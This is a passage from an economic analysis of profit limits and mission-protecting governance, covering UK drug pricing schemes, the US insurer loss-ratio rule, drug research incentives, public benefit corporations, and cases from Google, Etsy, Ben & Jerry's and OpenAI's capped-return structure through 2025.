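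The government let the profit limit weaken over the next 17 years. The 2009 agreement kept the 21 percent target and raised the research allowance to 30 percent of sales, but companies became slower to send in their accounts. Lee reports that almost a quarter of the returns for 2009 were still missing a year after the financial year ended. In 2014 the government let companies exceed their targets by 50 percent. The ABPI notes that by then most companies had chosen to have their profits measured against sales instead of capital.

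The 2014 agreement also introduced a limit on growth in the NHS's total bill for branded medicines. If the bill grew too fast, companies had to pay back a percentage of their sales. This let the government control spending without deciding how much profit each company had made. The UK government's *The 2019 Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing and Access* (2018) kept the profit limit but required companies to submit full accounts only if the department asked for them. The trade publication PMLive (2019) listed this change under reduced bureaucracy. The UK government's *2024 Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing, Access and Growth* no longer has the section that set the profit limit and required repayments.

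The new payments are far larger than the old ones. In 2019 companies had to pay 9.6 percent of their relevant sales, according to PPRI's *Recent and planned developments in pharmaceutical policies 2019* (2019), so a company with £100 million of relevant sales owed £9.6 million even if it had made a loss. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Manufacturers repay nearly £600m to NHS in first three months* reported that companies paid £597 million in the first three months of 2024. That is almost ten times what the profit limit had brought in over five years, though prices and sales were much higher by then.

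Britain had a successful drug industry throughout these years, and in 2004 it accounted for about a quarter of British manufacturers' research spending. But drug companies sell the same medicines all over the world, so a rarely reached limit on their British profits could have had little influence on which ones they developed. The 2014 agreement may have given them a clearer incentive to develop new medicines, because its new payments did not apply to medicines launched after it began.

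### How American insurers were rewarded for higher costs

The Affordable Care Act has limited US health insurers' margins since 2011. An insurer must spend at least 80 percent of its premiums on medical care if it sells to individuals or small employers, and at least 85 percent if it sells to large ones. The remaining 20 or 15 percent has to cover its administrative costs and profit. If it spends less than the minimum on care, it must return the difference to its customers.

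This rule limits profit as a share of revenue, so an insurer that has reached the limit can earn more only if its revenue grows. If it spends $800 million on care and collects $1 billion in premiums, it keeps $200 million. If spending on care rises to $880 million and premiums rise to $1.1 billion, it keeps $220 million. Shipbuilders had a similar incentive in the 1930s, when the Navy let them keep 10 percent of the price.

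The rule can raise costs even if premiums stay the same. Suppose an insurer with $100 million in premiums could cut its medical claims from $80 million to $76 million by spending $1 million on bargaining with hospitals and checking their bills.

| | Insurer controls costs | Insurer makes no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $100 million | $100 million |
| Medical claims | $76 million | $80 million |
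| Administrative costs | $10 million | $9 million |
| Profit without the rule | $14 million | $11 million |
| Refund under the 80 percent rule | $4 million | None |
| Profit under the rule | $10 million | $11 million |

Without the rule, the insurer gains $3 million by controlling its costs. Under the rule, it loses $1 million by doing so, because its customers receive everything it saves on claims and it still has to pay for the cost control. If it stops controlling costs, it makes more profit and its customers lose a $4 million refund.

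Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019), in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance*, tested whether insurers had responded in this way. They used the accounts that insurers filed in each state from 2005 to 2013, covering six years before the rule and three after. They compared insurers whose usual spending on care fell short of the new requirement with insurers that had already been spending enough. Anything else that raised medical costs across the industry should have affected both groups.

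Claims rose at the insurers that had been below the threshold, by almost exactly the amount they needed to reach it. The increase was 7 percent in the market for individuals and about 2 percent in the market for employers. That second estimate is imprecise, partly because the accounts combined small and large employers, which have different thresholds. Cicala and colleagues found little sign that premiums fell. Insurers seem to have cut their administrative spending slightly, but not by enough to have met the rule just by relabeling office costs as medical ones.

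Officials had counted the refunds as evidence that the rule was working. Insurers refunded more than $1 billion for 2011 and another $1.8 billion for the next four years. But the refunds shrank as insurers came into compliance, and an insurer could comply either by lowering its premiums or by letting claims rise.

The higher claims were not necessarily wasteful. Insurers may have paid hospitals more for the same treatment or covered more of their customers' bills. Victoria Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid themselves. The comparison also can't show how the rule affected the whole industry, because insurers that already complied may have changed their behavior too. Still, this is much better evidence than we have for The Spectator's claim that London's gas companies were wasteful, because the 80 percent rule was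 binding for many insurers, others provided a comparison, and costs went up.

### How expected revenue changes research

Neither case shows how much less research a drug company would do if it expected to earn less. Economists have estimated this by studying changes in the number of potential customers. As the baby boomers aged, demand rose for the drugs that middle-aged people take and fell for those that young people take. Companies could predict these changes, which did not depend on which diseases scientists had learned to treat.

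Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used this shift in the American population to predict the market for each type of drug. They found that when the potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new drugs of that type rose by about 4 to 6 percent. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used newer data from several countries and estimated the revenue companies could expect over a drug's lifetime. Their preferred estimate was that a 1 percent rise in expected revenue increased the number of new drugs by only 0.23 percent, which implies that each additional drug requires about $2.5 billion of extra revenue.

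If a profit limit reduced expected revenue by 10 percent, the later estimate implies about 2 percent fewer new drugs, while the earlier one implies at least 40 percent fewer. The earlier estimate can't apply to large cuts, because a 25 percent loss of revenue would then end drug development entirely. Both studies also compare types of drug with one another, and a company that expects less revenue from one market can move its scientists to another. The results are therefore better evidence that revenue affects the direction of research than that it affects the total amount.

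The timing of revenue matters too. A company usually patents a drug before testing it in people, and the patent lasts 20 years from the application. If testing and approval take 8 years, the company has 12 years of protected sales, but if they take 15, it has only 5. Trials of drugs for early-stage cancer tend to take longer, because researchers must wait longer to see whether patients survive.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared the number of cancer trials for patients with different life expectancies. Between 1973 and 2011, researchers ran about 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread, roughly nine in ten of whom would die within five years. They ran about 6,000 for patients with localized cancer, most of whom would live more than five years. They also ran more than 17,000 trials for patients whose cancer had returned, but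 only about 500 trials on preventing cancer.

Budish and colleagues checked whether early cancers simply offer fewer scientific opportunities by looking at blood cancers. For these, regulators often accept an early measure, such as the disappearance of cancer cells, instead of waiting for survival results. The shortage of research on patients with longer life expectancies was much smaller for blood cancers. They estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delay in reaching the market. Companies had less time to profit from treating patients with longer life expectancies, and neglected them without being told to.

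### Pills and biological drugs after 2022

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives companies a longer period of full revenue from some kinds of drug than from others. It lets Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, negotiate the prices of some of the drugs it spends the most on. A negotiated price can apply to a small-molecule drug, usually a pill, about 9 years after approval, and to a biological drug, which is made using living cells and usually injected, after about 13 years. The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026.

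The law limits prices, not profits, but it reduces what an investor can expect to earn from a successful pill. Suppose a drug would bring in $1 billion a year for 13 years, and a negotiated price would halve its yearly revenue. A biological drug would earn the full $13 billion. A pill would get the negotiated price after 9 years, so it would earn $9 billion before then and $2 billion in the next 4 years, about 15 percent less than the biological drug. By Dubois and colleagues' estimate, a loss of that size would mean 3 or 4 percent fewer new pills. The loss is smaller for drugs that younger people use, since Medicare buys few of them.

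Forecasts of the law's effect on the number of new drugs differ widely. In 2022 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress, expected about 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, out of about 1,300, with only one of those losses in the first decade. Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie of the University of Chicago studied an earlier version of the bill in 2021 and predicted 135 fewer by 2039, a figure the drug industry quoted widely. Philipson and Durie expected companies to lose more revenue than the budget office did, and to cut their research much more in response.

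Early evidence of a change comes largely from the industry. In 2025 researchers at the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, reported that companies were starting over a third fewer trials of already approved drugs each month than before the law. Such trials often test a drug against another disease, and a company has less reason to run one if the price may fall soon afterwards. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and investment in biotechnology was already falling from its pandemic peak. Companies had been moving toward biological drugs for years. The fall in trials therefore doesn't show that the law changed the direction of research. Showing that would require evidence that investment in pills fell further behind investment in biological drugs than the earlier trend would predict.

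The industry calls the four-year difference the "pill penalty" and wants Congress to remove it. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a change, and members of both houses introduced the EPIC Act, which would give pills the same 13 years as biological drugs. That July, Congress passed a budget law that exempted more rare-disease drugs from negotiation but left the difference in place.

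Giving pills 13 years would remove the reason to favor biological drugs, but Medicare would pay full price for pills for longer. Giving biological drugs only 9 years would also remove it and would save Medicare money, but companies would expect less revenue from both kinds of drug. Evidence from aging populations and cancer trials suggests that companies respond to such differences when they choose what to develop. It is much less clear how many drugs patients would lose if expected revenue fell for all drugs.

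## Public benefit corporations and companies that tell investors to expect less

Drug companies choose their research partly by what they expect it to earn many years later. A publicly traded company also has to consider its next quarterly earnings, because its share price usually falls when it earns less than investors expected. If this pressure leads managers to cut research or rush a product, a company might steer its technology by persuading investors to expect less, without limiting its profit.

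### How earnings targets affect research

Accounting rules require companies to deduct most research costs from profit in the year they pay them. A manager who cancels a $10 million project therefore raises that year's pre-tax profit by $10 million, and the company may not notice the loss of the invention for a decade.

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what they would do if their company was about to miss an earnings target. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005) reports that 80 percent would cut optional spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55 percent would delay a new project, even if the delay reduced the company's value. Because the question combined research with other spending, some of these executives might not have cut research. The answers also describe what the executives expected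 to do, which may differ from what they had done in the past.

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) studies American companies that applied to sell shares to the public between 1985 and 2003, comparing those that went ahead with those that withdrew and stayed private. Companies may withdraw because their prospects are poor, which would bias a simple comparison. Bernstein therefore used the movement of the Nasdaq stock index in the two months after each application, because a falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research.

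Going public reduced the quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40 percent, but didn't change how many it obtained. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less important work. The companies also bought more inventions from outside. Shareholder pressure is only one possible reason, since inventors who have just become rich on their shares may leave anyway. But the decline was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove, which fits the idea that managers feared disappointing the market.

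Selling shares also raises money that some technologies need. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu found in 2017 that in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, public companies spent more on research than similar private ones and produced better patents. A company that needs billions of dollars for equipment may have to accept pressure from shareholders to do the research at all.

### Investors who knowingly accept less

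Some investors will give up part of their return for a cause they support. Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda's *Impact Investing* (2021) found that venture capital funds that aim to do social or environmental good as well as make money earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than ordinary venture funds. The funds' investors might have expected more and been disappointed, so the study also estimated the return they could have predicted for each fund when they chose it. By that measure, they had accepted 2.5 to 3.7 points a year less for the sake of the cause.

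An investor who puts $1 million into a fund earning 12 percent a year has $3.1 million after ten years, while one who accepts 9 percent has $2.4 million.

Foundations, development organizations and public pension funds were among the most willing to accept lower returns. Investors with a strict legal duty to seek the best return, such as private pension funds, were much less willing. A company that wants investors who will accept lower returns may therefore find some if it can choose whom to sell shares to. Once its shares trade on an exchange, it loses that choice, and people who bought because of the mission can sell to people who don't know about it.

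### What Delaware law requires

A company can also write its mission into its legal form. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, created the public benefit corporation in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the company must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit against the interests of shareholders and of other people the company affects.

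The law leaves the balance almost entirely to the directors. Suppose delaying a product six months for extra testing would cost $50 million. A court will accept a decision either to delay or to release on time if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance. The directors owe no duty to the customers, neighbors or members of the public whom the benefit is supposed to help. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2 percent or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a listed company worth $10 billion, $2 million is only 0.02 percent of the shares, so a moderately rich shareholder could bring a case. But a shareholder with that much invested is more likely to complain about low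 profits than about neglect of the public benefit.

The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit. The directors set the objectives and choose the standards for measuring progress, and the report must include facts as well as their own assessment. The company doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

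A Delaware public benefit corporation can give up that status if its board proposes it and a simple majority of the shareholders' votes support it. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) notes that Delaware required a larger majority until 2020. The 2020 change also made it easier for companies to adopt the form. Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022) names the software company Veeva and the drug maker United Therapeutics as the first two major listed companies to convert. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon question whether the form can keep its value in a listed company now that shareholders can abandon it so easily.

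The law on public benefit corporations does not limit what founders or investors can earn. Such a company can charge as much as its customers will pay and distribute all its profit as dividends. When OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in 2025, the change put no ceiling on its investors' returns.

On July 29, 2026, Delaware's main business court issued its first ruling on what the directors of a public benefit corporation owe, according to Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. In the form's first 13 years, therefore, no one won a ruling from that court that directors had given the public too little weight. The case concerned the sale of a company. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must normally seek the best price for its shareholders, a rule known as Revlon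 after a 1986 case. The court held that this rule does not apply to public benefit corporations. Their directors may therefore have more freedom to choose a lower bid from a buyer who would protect the mission, but the law doesn't require them to.

Investors do not seem to regard backing a public benefit corporation as a sacrifice. For *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) collected data on every Delaware public benefit corporation and found that these companies raised venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary companies. Some of the money came from investors with social aims. Venture firms invested more in these companies after raising funds meant for social impact, and less after state governments passed rules against investing on social grounds. But founders who choose this legal form may also differ from other founders, for example by being more interested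 in venture capital to begin with.

An earlier study, *The Future or Fancy* (Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon, 2021), also looked at venture investment in these companies. It concluded that investors thought they could earn an acceptable return and may have treated the legal form as secondary. If so, the form has given these investors little reason to expect lower returns.

### Google's letter and the votes behind it

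When Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, included in the prospectus a letter they called an owner's manual. They told investors that Google would sacrifice short-term results when it saw a better long-term opportunity, and that it would not predict its quarterly earnings. They promised not to "shy away from high-risk, high-reward projects" and gave the example of a project with a 10 percent chance of earning a billion dollars. Such a project is worth $100 million on average, but it fails nine times out of ten, so it is risky for a manager whom shareholders can dismiss after a bad year.

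Page and Brin asked investors to accept later returns, not lower ones. They also made sure that impatient investors had little power over the company. The public bought shares with one vote each, while the founders and other early owners held shares with ten. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had 37.6 percent of the votes after the sale, and all the executives and directors together had 61.4 percent. In 2014, when continuing to issue shares threatened to weaken this control, Google created a new class of shares with no votes.

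The company made the kind of investments the letter described. It began working on self-driving cars in 2009, and in 2022 its parent company, Alphabet, still lost $6.1 billion on the cars and its other speculative businesses. That November the investment fund TCI, which owned more than $6 billion of Alphabet's shares, publicly urged it to employ fewer people and reduce these losses. TCI had no realistic way to replace the directors, because Page and Brin held about 51 percent of the votes. Alphabet cut 12,000 jobs two months later, as many of its competitors were doing, but it kept developing the cars.

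Google's advertising business was also extremely profitable, so investors who disliked the cars had little reason to fight over them. The votes may have mattered less than they would have in a struggling company.

### Etsy without the votes

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, made similar promises when it sold shares at $16 in April 2015. Its managers told investors they would put the long-term health of the business and its community of sellers ahead of short-term results. The company was also certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses how companies treat workers, customers and the environment. To keep the certification, Etsy would have had to become a public benefit corporation by the end of 2017.

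But each Etsy share had one vote, and no founder controlled the company. By spring 2017 its shares traded at around $11, it had lost about $30 million the year before, and its sales were growing more slowly. A small investment firm, black-and-white Capital, bought about 2 percent of the shares and accused the managers of wasting money. Two larger investors, TPG and Dragoneer, soon disclosed a combined stake of about 8 percent.

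That May Etsy's board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and within two months the company had announced it would cut about a fifth of its staff. In November Etsy dropped its plan to become a public benefit corporation and let the certificate lapse. The following year it raised its commission on sales from 3.5 to 5 percent.

By the end of 2018, Etsy's shares were worth more than four times what they had been before the investors arrived, and its sales were growing faster. The investors were probably right that the company had been badly run. Etsy's new managers kept some of its social aims, and in 2019 they began paying to offset the carbon emissions from deliveries. But the managers decided which aims to keep, and shareholders who had bought shares because of the company's earlier promises could not enforce those promises.

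If Etsy had already been a public benefit corporation in 2017, the same investors could still have pressed for a new chief executive, because shareholders elect the directors of a public benefit corporation just as they do in an ordinary company. The directors could have defended the old strategy more easily in court, but shareholders could have voted them out at the next election.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

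Unilever, a consumer goods company, faced the opposite problem after it bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. It owned all the shares but had agreed to let others make some of the decisions. Under the terms described in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), independent directors held nine of the 11 seats on the Ben & Jerry's board and chose their own successors. The board was responsible for the company's social mission and could block uses of the brand that it considered harmful. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

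Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disagreements private for about 20 years. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. Then, in July 2021, the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank, and Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's license.

Several American states sold their pension funds' investments in Unilever in response. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short time, but the company had just published disappointing results, so we can't tell how much of the loss was due to the ice cream dispute. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but even more of that loss could have had other causes.

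The board didn't get what it wanted, because in June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli manufacturer permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The independent directors sued and settled, then sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and withholding promised payments. Unilever denied censoring the company.

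In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business, including Ben & Jerry's, as a separate company, Magnum. Magnum set a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's independent directors and counted time already served, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the parent company had appointed.

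In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed most of the lawsuit. The judge found that the contract gave the board authority over the social mission but did not give the independent directors the right to sue on the company's behalf (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments for themselves (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

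Within days, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Co-founder Ben Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In September, Magnum filed its own claims, accusing Mittal of breaching her duties. Her lawyers called this an attempt to intimidate her, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

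The dispute was still going on at the start of December. The charitable foundation that Ben & Jerry's had funded planned to close by the end of the year. It blamed Magnum for cutting off its money, and Magnum disputed the foundation's account. Brady (2026) noted in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* that Ben & Jerry's sales had grown 9 percent so far in 2026.

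### The case against self-appointed guardians

Fried and Reiter use this history to argue against a type of control that AI developers have also adopted. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people, like the independent directors, who can override investors for the sake of a mission and whom investors can't replace. They share critics' usual worry that such guardians will give in to investors, but they also worry that guardians will do too much. A director who pursues profit can be judged by the share price, but there is no comparable measure of whether a guardian has served humanity, which makes it hard to reward good decisions or punish bad ones.

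A guardian's mistake can therefore hurt both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "Ben & Jerry's risk". Ben & Jerry's board wanted to end sales of its ice cream in the West Bank, but the manufacturer ended up with a permanent right to sell it there. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss the company's chief executive in 2023. They think guardians are safer if a large majority of investors can remove them, as at Anthropic, but accept that this also makes guardians less able to protect the public.

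The evidence is thin. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies with guardians of this kind, and they use two of those as examples of failure. They acknowledge that the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for two decades. They also disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes they analyze.

The history also supports a different explanation, that the guardians had too little power. Unilever could hand over the Israeli business because it controlled operations, and Magnum could change the rules for directors because it owned the company. *Social Mission Impossible*, a 2024 law review article, argues that Ben & Jerry's structure left its mission exposed to a parent company with unchecked power and different motives. On this view, the remedy is to give the mission stronger legal protection against the owner.

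Whether the board achieved the opposite of its aim is also debatable. It failed completely if it wanted to stop the sales, but partly succeeded if it mainly wanted to keep Ben & Jerry's from taking part in them, because the manufacturer now sells the ice cream under its own rights. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding.

Their objection about competition is harder to answer, because when any company holds back alone, rivals can take the profitable opportunities its guardians turn down.

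Guardians who focus on shareholders may also miss pressure from other groups. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that employees paid partly in shares, and suppliers with a stake in future profits, can push a company toward profit even when its ordinary shareholders have little power. For example, engineers the company can't replace may resign, which a board can't ignore as easily as a shareholder's complaint.

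### Why promises fail without control

Shareholders may abandon a mission even if most of them support it. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory the Harvard chapter builds on, give the example of a bidder who plans to raise a company's profits by polluting and offers shareholders $10 a share above the market price. Someone with 1,000 of the company's 100 million shares gains $10,000 by selling and knows that their decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome. They may sell even if they would gladly have given up the $10,000 to prevent the pollution. If everyone reasons this way, the takeover succeeds. Hart and Zingales therefore suggest that founders who want to protect a mission take power away from ordinary shareholders, for example by keeping shares with extra votes.

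The main difference between Google and Etsy is that Google's founders had the votes to ignore investors who later objected. Both companies told investors before they bought shares that short-term results would not come first. Google's large profits also helped, so the comparison doesn't prove that votes alone made the difference. At Ben & Jerry's, even a contract was not enough, because the people responsible for the mission could neither outvote the owner nor sue in the company's name. What a company tells investors probably matters most before they buy, when it can deter some investors and attract the patient ones that Barber, Morse and Yasuda found.

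A shareholder who controls the votes can protect whatever goals they choose, which may not include caution or public benefit. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta. In 2022 the company's virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion, and Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds. Shareholders complained publicly, but they could not make Zuckerberg stop spending on virtual reality.

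## OpenAI's cap on investor returns, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI gave control of its business to a nonprofit board that investors could not vote out, and limited what those investors could earn. The nonprofit still controls the company, but OpenAI dropped the limit after six years, before paying investors anything close to the maximum.

### A cap that let investors in

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit lab, and early supporters promised to donate $1 billion. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computers and staff. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so they created a for-profit arm that could offer investors and employees a return.

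OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, which it considered "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall as the risk did. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. According to documents described in Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*, the University of Michigan invested $20 million at least three years before ChatGPT appeared, and its claim ended at $2 billion, 100 times its investment. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", apparently for new investors.

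OpenAI also advised investors, in a notice it later published on its website, to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Unlike most donors, investors could still hope for a hundredfold return, but the advice made it harder for them to claim later that they had misunderstood.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the cap. The first was to share the gains from AGI widely. The second, which is closer to steering the technology's development, appears in a later statement quoted by Weiss, where OpenAI said it wanted investors and employees to have an incentive to develop AGI in a way that "balances commerciality with safety and sustainability".

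The cap was a restraint by the standards of an ordinary startup, which would have promised its investors more. But OpenAI had previously promised investors nothing, and the capped company was designed to move faster than the nonprofit laboratory it replaced. The new structure let OpenAI raise far more money than before, and OpenAI announced that its research would continue "at increased pace and scale".

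### Microsoft's billions

In March 2019 OpenAI described itself as "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". In July it took $1 billion from Microsoft. Co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI would license some of its technology to pay for its research, but never where a license conflicted with its mission. The next year Microsoft obtained an exclusive license to the language model GPT-3, as GeekWire recounts. OpenAI changed direction and began selling products to cover the cost of computers. The cap limited how much of the proceeds investors could take, but it gave OpenAI no reason to avoid sales.

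Microsoft invested another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. Fortune (2023) reported that by then OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centers as well as its money.

OpenAI did not publish the later caps, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, noted in 2025 that their size was "not transparent". Some of the figures came out in 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. In a January 2023 memo to the board, Microsoft's president put the company's return at $92 billion on $13 billion invested, or about seven times its money. Weiss mentions a rumor that the cap on the first $1 billion, invested in 2019, was 20 times. If so, that money could return $20 billion and the other $12 billion could return $72 billion, or six times the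 amount invested. The caps on new money had fallen, as OpenAI said they would.

However, the same agreement let them rise again. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that Microsoft's $92 billion would grow with inflation and by a further 20 percent a year from 2025, until OpenAI had paid it. Ignoring inflation, the time *t* needed to double the cap follows from

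1.2^*t* = 2, so *t* = ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 3.8 years.

If the increases came once a year, the fourth would have taken Microsoft's maximum to $191 billion.

The rising cap could have made investors more patient. At a 10 percent cost of capital, $92 billion paid in ten years is worth about $35 billion today, so an investor with a fixed claim has a reason to hurry the company. If the claim grows by 20 percent a year, the investor gains by waiting, as long as the company can eventually pay. But the extra money would have come from the nonprofit's share, which is why David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, criticized the increases.

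Microsoft also wanted benefits that the cap did not limit. In an April 2022 email quoted by The Next Web, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, worried that Microsoft would become "the next IBM" while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and let it place 20 engineers inside OpenAI, about a tenth of OpenAI's engineering staff. The cap did not apply to what Microsoft earned by selling its own AI products.

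### The board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board, which no shareholder vote could overrule, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Its members accused him of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had concerns about safety procedures.

By the next day Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ Altman and anyone who left with him. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss him, testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threats to leave together much more credible. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a company that could no longer do its work. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Nadella admitted vetoing some candidates for the new board and approving others. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the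 board, said the outgoing directors had formally made the appointments.

The nonprofit's control made the dismissal possible, but it was reversed because the company depended on its staff and on Microsoft. The cap did little to help the board, though people with less to gain might have been expected to object less. It limited only the largest possible gains, and with the whole investment at risk, Microsoft and the employees still had a great deal to lose below their caps.

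It is also uncertain what the board would have done differently if it had won. Its main complaint was that it could not trust Altman, and the testimony doesn't identify a particular model it wanted to delay or cancel.

### New investors refuse the cap

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that it change its structure and remove the cap within two years. A larger investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank came with a deadline at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*. If OpenAI missed the deadlines, investors in the two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion. These terms are the clearest sign that the cap mattered to investors, who used their bargaining power to get rid of it.

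That December OpenAI also proposed to end the nonprofit's control and give it shares in exchange. A group that included AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control but the company would have a "normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

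Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not when there were many successful AGI companies. His argument works better as a point about raising money than as a claim that competition would keep profits below the cap, because in that case there was no need to remove it, and investors would not have insisted. Suppose two developers each have a 10 percent chance of returning 50 times an investment and otherwise return nothing. If one of them caps returns at 6 times the investment, an investor can expect only 0.6 times the money from it, compared with 5 times from the other. The capped developer can't make up the difference by selling its shares at a lower price, because the cap depends on the sum invested, regardless of how many shares that sum buys. With a single dominant developer, investors who wanted a share of AGI would have had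 nowhere else to invest.

Investors did give way on control, but they may have lost little by doing so. Almost all the board's members had changed since 2023, and Axios judged that the board was now "much more tightly under" Altman's control. The attorneys general could also have gone to court to protect a charity's control of its assets. They accepted payment in shares in exchange for the cap.

### The terms of October 2025

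OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, held shares worth about $130 billion and would receive more if the company's value reached a milestone. The foundation's shares made up 26 percent of the company. Fortune reported that Microsoft received 27 percent, worth around $135 billion, and keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, and the new agreement lifted an old restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

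Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set detailed conditions for not opposing the plan. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk standards. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he had secured concessions that charitable assets would serve their intended purpose, that safety would have priority and that OpenAI would stay in California.

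These conditions apply directly to how much care OpenAI takes, unlike the cap. On safety, they are also stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law, which lets directors weigh an extra month of testing against its cost to shareholders. But they depend on directors using their powers. At the time of the trial, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the committee's chair has to tell colleagues from that same small group when a product must wait.

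### What the nonprofit gave up

Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received whatever remained after investors and employees reached their caps. Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI eventually distributes and *C* the total of the capped claims. The nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was smaller than *C*. With 26 percent of the shares it receives 0.26*V*. The old terms are better for it if

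*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > *C*/0.74 ≈ 1.35*C*.

Schizer testified that the claims under the 2023 agreement came to $275 billion, which puts the break-even point at about $372 billion. (His total included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit itself, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. The table leaves this out.)

| Total value distributed | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | Nonprofit's share at 26 percent |
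|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
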